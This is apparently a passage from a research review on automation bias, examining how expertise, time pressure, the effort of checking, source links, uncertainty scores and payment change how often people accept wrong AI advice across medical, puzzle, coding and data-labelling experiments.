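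Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Their AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the balance between radiologists and AI may be different with newer systems.

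The Danish experiment shows that experts can discount an AI even when they know exactly how accurate it is. In its first part, physicians estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing one result from either a dipstick or the AI. Both tests were described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one. The dipstick changed the physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI changed them by 7.6 points less. About a third of the physicians (34%) barely responded to the AI in most cases, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

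The physicians mainly discounted the AI's negative results. At this accuracy, a negative result should lower a 50% chance of infection to 25%. On average, physicians with the dipstick would lower it to about 23%, and those with the AI to about 35%. Physicians with the AI were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result. Danish doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good evidence against infection, and the researchers think the physicians had no such rule for the AI. If so, their expertise helped them interpret the familiar test but not an equally accurate new one. Ignoring the AI wasn't a sign of greater skill, because physicians who ignored it prescribed about as well in practice as those who used it.

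Senior specialists can also be too ready to overrule a good system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Across clinicians of all levels, those who accepted it were right 96% of the time.

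### Errors that experts reject and errors they share

Expertise protects best when the AI contradicts something the expert already has right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. By the paper's count, nearly equal shares of the two groups rejected correct advice (44.4% and 45.1%).

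The cadets' advantage is probably real, but its cause is unclear. They were right in 77% of the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for these practice scores. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so either military training or more experience with AI could explain it.

The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. They cover about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting the AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When it was wrong, the experiment would record a false confirmation as a success.

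Medical studies also find that experience helps people resist an AI that contradicts them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experienced physicians resisted an AI's wrong explanations better than medical students did. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced of six breast radiologists gave up a correct first reading for wrong AI advice in 38.3% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the most experienced, though each group had only two people.

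This protection has a limit, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors. An expert working alone would get 12 of those cases right and make the same mistake as the AI in the other 8. If the expert gives up a quarter of the 12 correct answers when the AI disagrees, and never questions an answer when the AI agrees, 3 + 8 = 11 errors get through. A novice working alone would get only 6 right and make the AI's mistake in the other 14. If the novice gives up half of the 6 correct answers and also never questions an answer when the AI agrees, 3 + 14 = 17 errors get through. The expert does better mainly because they share fewer of the AI's mistakes.

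Training this expert to stand by a correct judgment could stop at most 3 of the 11 errors. To find any of the other 8, someone would have to check cases where the expert and the AI agree, for example by comparing a random sample of them with laboratory results.

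## Whether time pressure makes people accept more errors

Checking cases where an expert and an AI agree takes time, and a reviewer with a deadline may not have it. One would expect reviewers to let more AI errors through under deadlines, because checking takes time away from other work that is waiting.

But using an AI also takes time, because a person has to read its answer, compare it with their own and decide whether to switch. Someone in a hurry may skip these steps and keep their first answer. Time pressure would then reduce the number of AI errors in the finished work, though it would probably increase the number of the person's own errors.

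The effect of time pressure may depend on which answer is quicker to give. If an AI has already filled in a form, leaving its answers unchanged is quickest, but if the reviewer has already written an answer and the AI then disagrees, it is quickest to ignore the AI. The deference view predicts that a deadline won't matter much, because people who defer to the AI wouldn't have checked its work even with more time.

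A deadline also makes people worse at the task itself, which makes error acceptance rates harder to interpret. Suppose an AI gets 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A reviewer with plenty of time would get 60 of them right alone, but switches 20 of those to the wrong answer after seeing the AI's, so 60 errors pass. In a hurry, the same reviewer would get only 45 right alone. If they again switch 20, 75 errors pass. The error acceptance rate rises from 60% to 75%, although the number of right answers given up is still 20. The share of right answers given up, however, rises from 33% to 44%. Two studies of time pressure can therefore seem to disagree just because they report different measures.

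### Ten seconds per tissue sample

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure, using the same design as in their study of false confirmation. Twenty-eight pathology staff estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI did very well on about half of the images and made errors of various sizes on the rest.

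The researchers counted an estimate as right if it and the true value were on the same side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test needs. By this standard, 19 of the 280 aided estimates made without a countdown were negative consultations (right estimates that became wrong after wrong advice), as were 19 of the 280 made with one.

These equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure has no effect. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so time pressure could have raised the true rate from about 7% to 11%, or lowered it to 3%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the estimates were independent, when each person gave 20 of them.

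The counts also don't include how many right estimates people started with. Without AI, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. If they started with fewer right estimates under the countdown, the same 19 switches would be a larger share of those estimates.

In the negative consultations, the final estimates missed the true value by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily have produced it.

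The evidence that people relied more on the AI is stronger because it draws on nearly all the estimates. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. But Rosbach and colleagues used the version of the measure that ignores the direction in which people changed their estimates. If the countdown made people's estimates less consistent between the two rounds, the measure could rise even if the AI had no more influence than before.

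Greater reliance on the AI doesn't seem to have done much harm overall. The countdown raised the average error by about 0.5 points for people with AI (from 11.7 to 12.2) and by about 1.7 points for people without it, though the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

More experienced staff relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted participants into four groups, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and the weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The difference between the least and most experienced groups is therefore 0.18, about a third of the average of 0.51. However, the least experienced group had only two people, and the most experienced had 15.

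This measure covers good advice as well as bad, so it doesn't show that experienced staff were better at rejecting errors. It also doesn't show whether experience protects people in a hurry, because the analysis of experience left out time pressure.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave tested a time limit in their second study, using the same kind of reasoning puzzles as in their first. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Both groups could consult an assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on all but one of the puzzles.

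When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% with one. They consulted it slightly less often with the limit, on 49.9% of puzzles instead of 53.9%. But on the puzzles where the assistant was available, the share of right answers fell from 51.9% without the limit to 38.9% with it.

Both can be true because people can get a puzzle wrong without copying the AI's mistake. With the time limit, the share of right answers on the puzzle without the assistant fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, so people were worse at solving puzzles themselves. They also followed the assistant's right answers less often, 67.4% of the time instead of 80.3%. Even those who rejected a wrong answer had less time to find the right one. When the assistant was wrong, people who consulted it on at least two puzzles gave the right answer 20.4% of the time without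 the limit and 12.1% with it.

Some of this fall in accuracy comes from the scoring. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if the 30 seconds ran out, so the accuracy figures combine wrong answers with missing ones. Someone who ran out of time just before typing the right answer got the same score as someone who copied the AI's mistake.

Timeouts may also hide an increase in how readily people followed wrong advice. With the time limit, the follow rate for right advice fell from 80.3% to 67.4%. If the follow rates count a timeout as not following, and people who finished in time followed right advice as often as those without a limit, about 16% of these puzzles must have timed out. If timeouts were as common when the advice was wrong, people who finished in time followed it about 86% of the time, up from 74.6% without a limit. The true figure could be quite different, since the time limit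 may have made people more likely to reject right advice. But the small drop in the published rate for wrong advice, from 74.6% to 72.3%, doesn't rule out a real increase.

In the experiment, a timeout left no answer. But if a reviewer at work runs out of time on an AI-written report, the report may go out as it is, and any mistake in it counts as an accepted error.

The time limit may have removed what little ability people had to tell good advice from bad, though the change was not statistically significant. Without the limit, people followed right advice 80.3% of the time and wrong advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% and 72.3% under the limit.

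The puzzles are also a poor way to test whether hurried people fall back on their own first answer. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, so people who ignore the assistant and follow their intuition will often give the same wrong answer as people who copy it. A better test would use AI mistakes that people rarely make themselves.

### Advice before or after a first answer

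*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test by varying when the advice arrived. Participants recruited online played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and the rules for finding the best medicine, so anyone who took the time could check the AI's suggestion. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

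Some participants saw the AI's suggestion together with the question. Others answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Another group got a random mix of these two arrangements and questions without AI, and the last group had no AI.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each question. The question timer turned orange and then red, but people could keep working after it reached zero. The other half had the same 20 minutes without timers, so the experiment tested the effect of visible timers rather than of a shorter session.

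People who saw the AI's suggestion with the question took 76 seconds per question without timers and 41 seconds with them. When the suggestion was wrong or second-best, they gave it as their answer 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them, a statistically significant increase. This supports the cost-benefit view, since people who could check the answer seem to have checked less when they felt hurried. But both rates include second-best medicines, which earned half marks, so 59% is not the share of wrong medicines that people accepted.

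Among people who answered first, the rate rose less, from 36% to 44%. This fits the idea that hurried people choose the quickest answer, since these participants could save time by keeping the one they had already given. Their increase was 10 points smaller than the first group's, but the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the evidence that the two groups differ is weak. In the group with the mixture, the rate fell under time pressure, from 50% to 44%.

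People also accept more errors when they work faster. At these speeds, a person who saw suggestions with the questions would finish about 16 questions in 20 minutes without timers and accept about 3 poor suggestions. With timers, they would finish about 29 and accept about 7. They would also treat many more aliens correctly, because their average score per question fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Without AI, it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. An organisation that counts only finished cases would probably consider the timers a success.

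In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant increase in accepted errors under time pressure. Each person worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. When the AI's suggestion appeared with the question, people accepted 51% of poor suggestions without timers and 56% with them. People kept working quickly after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions more alike. The same may have happened to Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists, who also worked both with and without a countdown. If so, their experiment understates the effect of time pressure.

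People who accepted many poor suggestions in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. Personality questions did not reliably identify these people in advance. In an exploratory analysis of the group with the mixture, they scored 55% on hard questions under time pressure when the suggestion came first, and 70% when they had to answer first.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to look at a problem before giving a first answer and the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task, but people with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. This is the clearest support for the prediction that people in a hurry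 fall back on their own answer. The participants had already committed to an answer, and changing it took time.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. They limited only the first look at the photographs, which disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and let people take as long as they liked to answer. People then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

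People changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. This may be sensible, because if a shorter look makes people less accurate, they have more reason to switch. In the earlier example, an AI that was right 80% of the time was right in 73% of its disagreements with a novice who was right 60% of the time. If the novice were right 75% of the time, the AI would be right in only 57% of their disagreements.

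When the system was wrong, its verdict lowered people's accuracy at every viewing time. Hua and colleagues predicted a larger drop after shorter looks but found no significant difference. However, people lost a larger share of their starting accuracy after two seconds (44%) than after ten (31%). Averaged across first and final answers, accuracy on these cases was also lower after shorter looks. More of the system's errors therefore probably got through under time pressure, but mainly because people had seen less of the photographs.

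This evidence is also thin, because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, showed the expected pattern but no significant effects. Neither experiment shows what happens when people have less time to check an AI's answer, because participants could not look at the photographs again after seeing the answer.

### Why older experiments disagreed

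Earlier studies had conflicting results. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Stephen Rice's group found in 2008 that people relied more on automation under time limits, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people predicting students' performance with an AI's help stayed closer to its prediction when they had less time. Those with relevant knowledge moved away from it more effectively. But Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure had no significant effect on how strongly a first number influenced consumers' judgments of prices.

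Time pressure can improve decisions by making people rely more on automation that is usually right. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people worked with highly reliable automation. With enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the automation alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the automation or better. With an unreliable system, relying on it more would let more mistakes through.

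People can also use a system more often and still examine its answers just as closely. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who planned missile strikes with an automated aid, and changed the timing requirements towards the end of the mission. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants approached the problem.

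Final answers alone don't show how much people checked, so a more direct measure is how much of the evidence they looked at. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which people searched less of the image when they were under greater time pressure and had an automated aid. But searching less of the image lets an error through only if the skipped part would have revealed it.

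### A countdown is not a busy day

Most of these experiments set a time limit for each case. At work, time pressure more often comes from the number of cases. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists have deadlines because of the volume of samples, not because of a time limit on each one.

A busy reviewer with one deadline for a whole batch can decide where to spend time. A pathologist with 60 samples to finish by noon can take five seconds over an easy one and two minutes over a difficult one, which isn't possible with a limit of ten seconds per sample. An experiment with a strict countdown for each item therefore can't test whether people under a deadline drop their least valuable checks first, as the cost-benefit view predicts. It may also exaggerate the harm from time pressure, because it cuts short the difficult cases, where extra time is most useful.

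Experimental time limits can be much tighter than those at work. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger at passport control. An officer has other tasks in that time, but still has much longer to compare a face with a photograph than an experimental limit of two seconds allows.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance programmers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The deadline applied to the whole job, so the programmers could divide their time as they wished. Software recorded their work, and an AI model then classified how they had used the AI tools' output.

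Programmers with one hour used the output with little or no change in 25.6% of their recorded interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They rejected it in 15.6%, compared with 22.8% for the four-hour group. They also asked the AI to do more of the work, while the four-hour group used it more for planning. The researchers estimated how many steps each programmer would have needed without AI. By that estimate, AI saved 45% of the steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group.

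This is the best evidence here that a realistic deadline leads people to use AI output with less revision. But it is weak evidence about whether they accept more errors, because the researchers didn't plant any mistakes, and a programmer who uses correct code unchanged has done nothing wrong. The classification also agreed with human judgments only about 80% of the time. The two groups reported nearly the same mental workload, so the shorter deadline may not have felt much more demanding.

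Heavy workload can also mean doing several things at once. Rosbach and colleagues note that human factors research has mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, although the bias also occurs when people have only one task. Multitasking can make people miss errors even without a deadline because it divides their attention. Results from a single task with a countdown may therefore not apply to a nurse watching several monitors.

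Fatigue is separate from time pressure, since a tired reviewer may have plenty of time. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how people worked with automated aids when they were short of sleep. None of the experiments with timers made people work while tired or interrupted them in the middle of a check, so they don't show whether fatigue or interruptions let more errors through.

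*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a plan by economists at Clemson University to have 400 people count objects in images with help from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. The trial was due to finish in October 2026, and the registry entry lists no results. Everyone has the same time limit for each image, and only the penalty for a wrong answer differs between groups. The trial can therefore show how penalties change people's use of AI under a time limit, but not how the time limit itself affects it.

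## Whether cheaper checks and rewards for accuracy reduce accepted errors

People should accept fewer wrong outputs when checking takes less time and effort or a right answer earns more, if they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Neither change should matter much if they simply defer to the AI or couldn't recognise the error even if they checked.

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues supported the cost-benefit view for both easier checks and rewards for accuracy, but the errors were unusually easy to see. Other researchers have varied checking effort and rewards using company reports, medical questions, computer code and hotel reviews, with much less uniform results.

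### Having to type the right figure

In a labelling experiment published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten figures, each shown with its table. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Accepting a figure took one click for everyone. The researchers scored the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

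People who had to type the correct value flagged fewer figures than people who only had to flag errors. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ after statistical adjustment.

The fall in false rejections must have been larger than the rise in accepted errors. With four wrong figures and three right ones, if the error acceptance rate rose by 3 percentage points, the false rejection rate would have to fall by about 9 points for overall accuracy to rise by 2 points. The extra work therefore made people less likely to flag figures without making them less accurate overall. They may have flagged only the figures they felt sure were wrong, or some may have found while searching for a replacement that the AI's figure was right.

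Having to type a number makes an error harder to correct but no harder to detect, so this is evidence only about the effort of correction. The added effort was also tiny, since someone who noticed that a figure came from the wrong year could usually see the right one in the next column. Beck and colleagues describe the effect as a weak tendency to avoid work by leaving errors unreported. A reviewer who has to rewrite a page, or justify every objection to a manager, has a much stronger reason to stay silent, but the experiment can't show how much stronger the effect would be. To remove the incentive altogether, the researchers suggest having one group judge the AI's outputs and another correct them.

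The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than the typing did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt values, such as a number with two digits confused, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company. Those rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants could read them with almost no effort, but applying them took more understanding than most participants had.

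The same problem occurred in reverse in one table, where the AI's value was correct but only someone who knew the two standard ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity could tell. Just 21% of participants handled it correctly. With so few tables, one confusing table could account for much of the gap between error types. Still, the knowledge view predicts this pattern, and a check that took less time or effort would not have changed it.

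Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more correct ones and were more accurate overall. The 1,230 participants with attitude data had filled in the questionnaire a week before the task, so their scepticism can't have come from catching this AI in a mistake, as it could have in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

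But part of that advantage comes from the study's design. Because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, while one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. If an AI is wrong only once in twenty outputs, the same suspicion could easily lower accuracy.

### Links that most people never open

Links to sources make an answer easier to check, because a reader can open the evidence instead of searching for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such links on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. Theta was wrong on half of them. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three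 links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, adding links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. Explanations raised acceptance of both wrong and right answers. Like Vasconcelos and colleagues, Fok and Weld attribute such results to explanations that don't help people verify the answer, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when the answer came alone, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. The wrong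 answers to these questions often looked more plausible.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. This is consistent with the cost-benefit view. Participants received a flat $3.75 for about 15 minutes' work, or roughly 25 cents a minute. They took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link, and a right answer earned them nothing extra.

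When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% of the time with links they left unopened, and 37.0% of the time when they opened one. People opened a link in only a quarter of cases, but taken at face value, those cases account for slightly more than half of the total gain. The links might also have worked in some other way, or merely reassured people, but the gain from unopened links is small enough to be chance.

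These figures probably overstate how much the links help, because the people who open them may be more careful to begin with. They do make it less likely that unopened links lead readers to accept errors. Links did raise average confidence in wrong answers without an explanation, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The absence of links also made some people suspicious, and 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources.

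People who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may have opened one of the three pages and missed the relevant line, while others may have read it and accepted Theta's answer anyway. The click logs don't distinguish between these cases.

Participants could have caught some of Theta's errors without a link. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part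 of the gap. Still, the 69.7% acceptance rate fits poorly with the cost-benefit view, because noticing the Brazil error took only one rough division of numbers already on the screen.

A check that takes less effort can also catch fewer errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging an AI's answers about a document: the full document, the most relevant passages, and an explanation by a language model. The explanation required the least reading, but people who used it accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. When the answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was highest with the full document, although the paper reports this only as a numerical difference. Readers can confirm a single fact from a few extracted passages, but they can't tell from those passages what a summary has left out.

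In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet many still relied on a chatbot's wrong answers. Some checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot. This takes almost no effort but does little to catch errors, because the second answer is likely to repeat the mistake in the first.

### When a score takes the place of a search

An AI can also display how uncertain it is, which gives people a quick hint about where to look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded how people used such hints. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants could open the links in the AI's answer or use a Google search panel beside it, and software logged both. One group saw no uncertainty information.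 The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

Showing people a score for each step reduced checking. Those who saw scores opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 64.6% with scores and 65.7% without, and both groups accepted about half of the wrong answers.

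The checks that people dropped may have been the least useful ones. People who saw step scores searched the web for about 16% of the AI's right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. Without scores, search rates did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The scores may therefore have helped people focus their checks on answers that were more likely to be wrong, as the cost-benefit view predicts.

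Another possible explanation is that the checks never did much good, so losing some of them did no harm. The questions were hard for laypeople even with Google. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

The shaded words, by contrast, raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but people who saw them opened links and searched about as often as people who saw no uncertainty display. So the number of checks did not predict how often people accepted the AI's answer. This is a problem for any study that uses click counts to measure scrutiny.

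### Checking code by running it

Programmers can often check AI-written code by running it, and software can make that easier. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) describes an experiment with an editor that shows the values inside a program as it runs. Programmers without this display had to do more work to see the same values.

Six attempts to judge the AI's suggestions failed, all in the group without the display. In one task, programmers accepted suggestions they should not have, and in the other they trusted the AI too little. The paper attributes both kinds of failure to the effort of checking. This is more convincing than deference to the AI, which would explain only the first kind. However, six failures are very few, and the display helps only in tasks where running the code shows whether it works.

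The display made suggestions easier to check but did not necessarily help programmers fix the faulty ones. Beck and colleagues instead changed how much work it took to correct an error. A programmer who can see that the code is wrong but doesn't know how to fix it may still be tempted to keep it.

Another approach turns the check into a few small questions. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) evaluates a system in which an AI writes tests for its own code suggestions, and the programmer either confirms whether a test is right or supplies the correct output. Participants generally managed this on the selected tasks, but the paper warns that it may not work as well for complicated programs. Programmers can't answer the questions if they don't know what the output should be.

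Making checks easier may also achieve little if people copy colleagues who don't check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population of AI users who respond to what others do. In the model, easier checks alone did not reduce the harm from overreliance, because users were still influenced by others who didn't check. Making checks highly visible to others led nearly everyone to verify. These results depend on assumptions about how much people imitate each other, which the researchers have not yet estimated from real behaviour.

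A preliminary study by Kim and colleagues provides tentative evidence in the same direction. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud for the researchers. They opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the later online experiment. Being observed may have made them more diligent, but they also held open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

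### Bonuses, penalties and a usually wrong AI

Besides changing the correction cost, Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, accepted errors or false rejections. It was a weak incentive, since a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth an average of 7.5 pence for ten tables, and participants already received £1.95 in ordinary pay. The researchers also suspect that participants were already trying hard and were held back by the difficulty of the task, which required knowledge of emissions accounting that a bonus could not provide.

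The same experiment varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people treated the other seven. Someone who weighs the effort of checking against its benefit should check more after seeing three errors in a row. But the experiment apparently gave participants no feedback, so many may not have known the figures were wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues offered a more immediate reward in three of their experiments on film details, which had about 2,500 participants altogether. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

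| Experiment | Right answers with AI, unpaid → paid | Right answers without AI, unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule shown once, advice on request | 10% → 17% | 28% → 33% |
| Reminder with every question, advice on request | 11% → 16% | 28% → 27% |
| Reminder with every question, advice always shown | 7% → 14% | 27% → 27% |

Payment made people with access to AI more accurate in every experiment. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, payment made them do so slightly less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the second experiment. In the third, they could not avoid the AI's advice, and payment still doubled the share of right answers, so some people must have seen the AI's wrong answer and rejected it. The experiments did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. But if payment had led many of them to search the web, it should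 also have made people without AI more accurate, and in the last two experiments it did not. It seems more likely that payment made people rely on their memory of the film.

That supports the cost-benefit view, since knowledge stayed the same and only the stakes changed. But the improvement was partial: in the second experiment, access to AI still lowered the share of right answers by 11 percentage points with payment, compared with 17 without it.

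In the second experiment, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI declined 41% and lost about 3 cents. The participants with AI would have done better by declining every question. Payment gave them a reason to avoid mistakes, but they didn't know they were making them. Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and in the one experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100.

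Larger sums did no better on a harder task. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People typically get 55% of these right, hardly more than by guessing. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. Each of them worked under three payment rules, with eight reviews for each:

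- 50 cents for a right answer
- 50 cents for a right answer and a loss of 80 cents for a wrong one
- 50 cents for a right answer, but only within 30 seconds

The penalty raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30, so someone with the usual score of 55% would lose an average of 8.5 cents per review. Participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 6% less often than under the plain bonus if the AI gave no explanation, and 8% less often if the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

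The extra time people took shows that they responded to the stakes, but it didn't help, because looking at a review for longer doesn't reveal who wrote it. The extra thought may even have made people doubt first answers that were right, although the experiment can't establish this. The experiment also had no unpaid condition, so it tests whether adding a penalty to a bonus helps, not whether the bonus itself does.

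Under the time limit, people took about 20 of the 30 seconds allowed for each review. When the AI gave an explanation, they stuck with correct first answers less often after wrong advice, and were less accurate overall. One participant wrote that in the timed cases they "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

### Puzzles with pay and immediate feedback

Rewards worked most clearly in Shaw and Nave's third study, which used the same kind of reasoning puzzles as their first two. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither rewards nor feedback. As in the second study, everyone could consult an unreliable AI assistant on all but one of the puzzles.

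People with pay and feedback overruled the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% vs. 87.6%), so general distrust can't explain the difference. On these figures, d′, which measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, is about 1.2 with pay and feedback and 0.3 without.

The study combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Besides motivating people, feedback immediately shows someone who followed the assistant to a wrong answer that the assistant makes mistakes and that the puzzles have a catch. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback also made students harder for an unreliable AI to persuade.

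Under the checking rule, feedback could matter more than money. Suppose a right answer earns 20 cents, a check finds 80% of errors, and a participant believes the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 cents. If feedback raises the participant's estimate to 50%, the same check is worth 8 cents. To get the same increase with money alone, an experimenter would have to raise the reward to $2 per puzzle.

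The experiments with rewards differ on all of these points:

| Study | Reward for accuracy | Feedback on each answer | Could people find the error? | Response to wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | None described | Usually, but seldom if it broke the rules | No clear change |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost | None described | Only if they remembered the film or looked it up | 5 to 7 points more right answers |
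| Haduong and Smith | 80-cent penalty on top of a 50-cent bonus | Only in practice | Rarely | No improvement |
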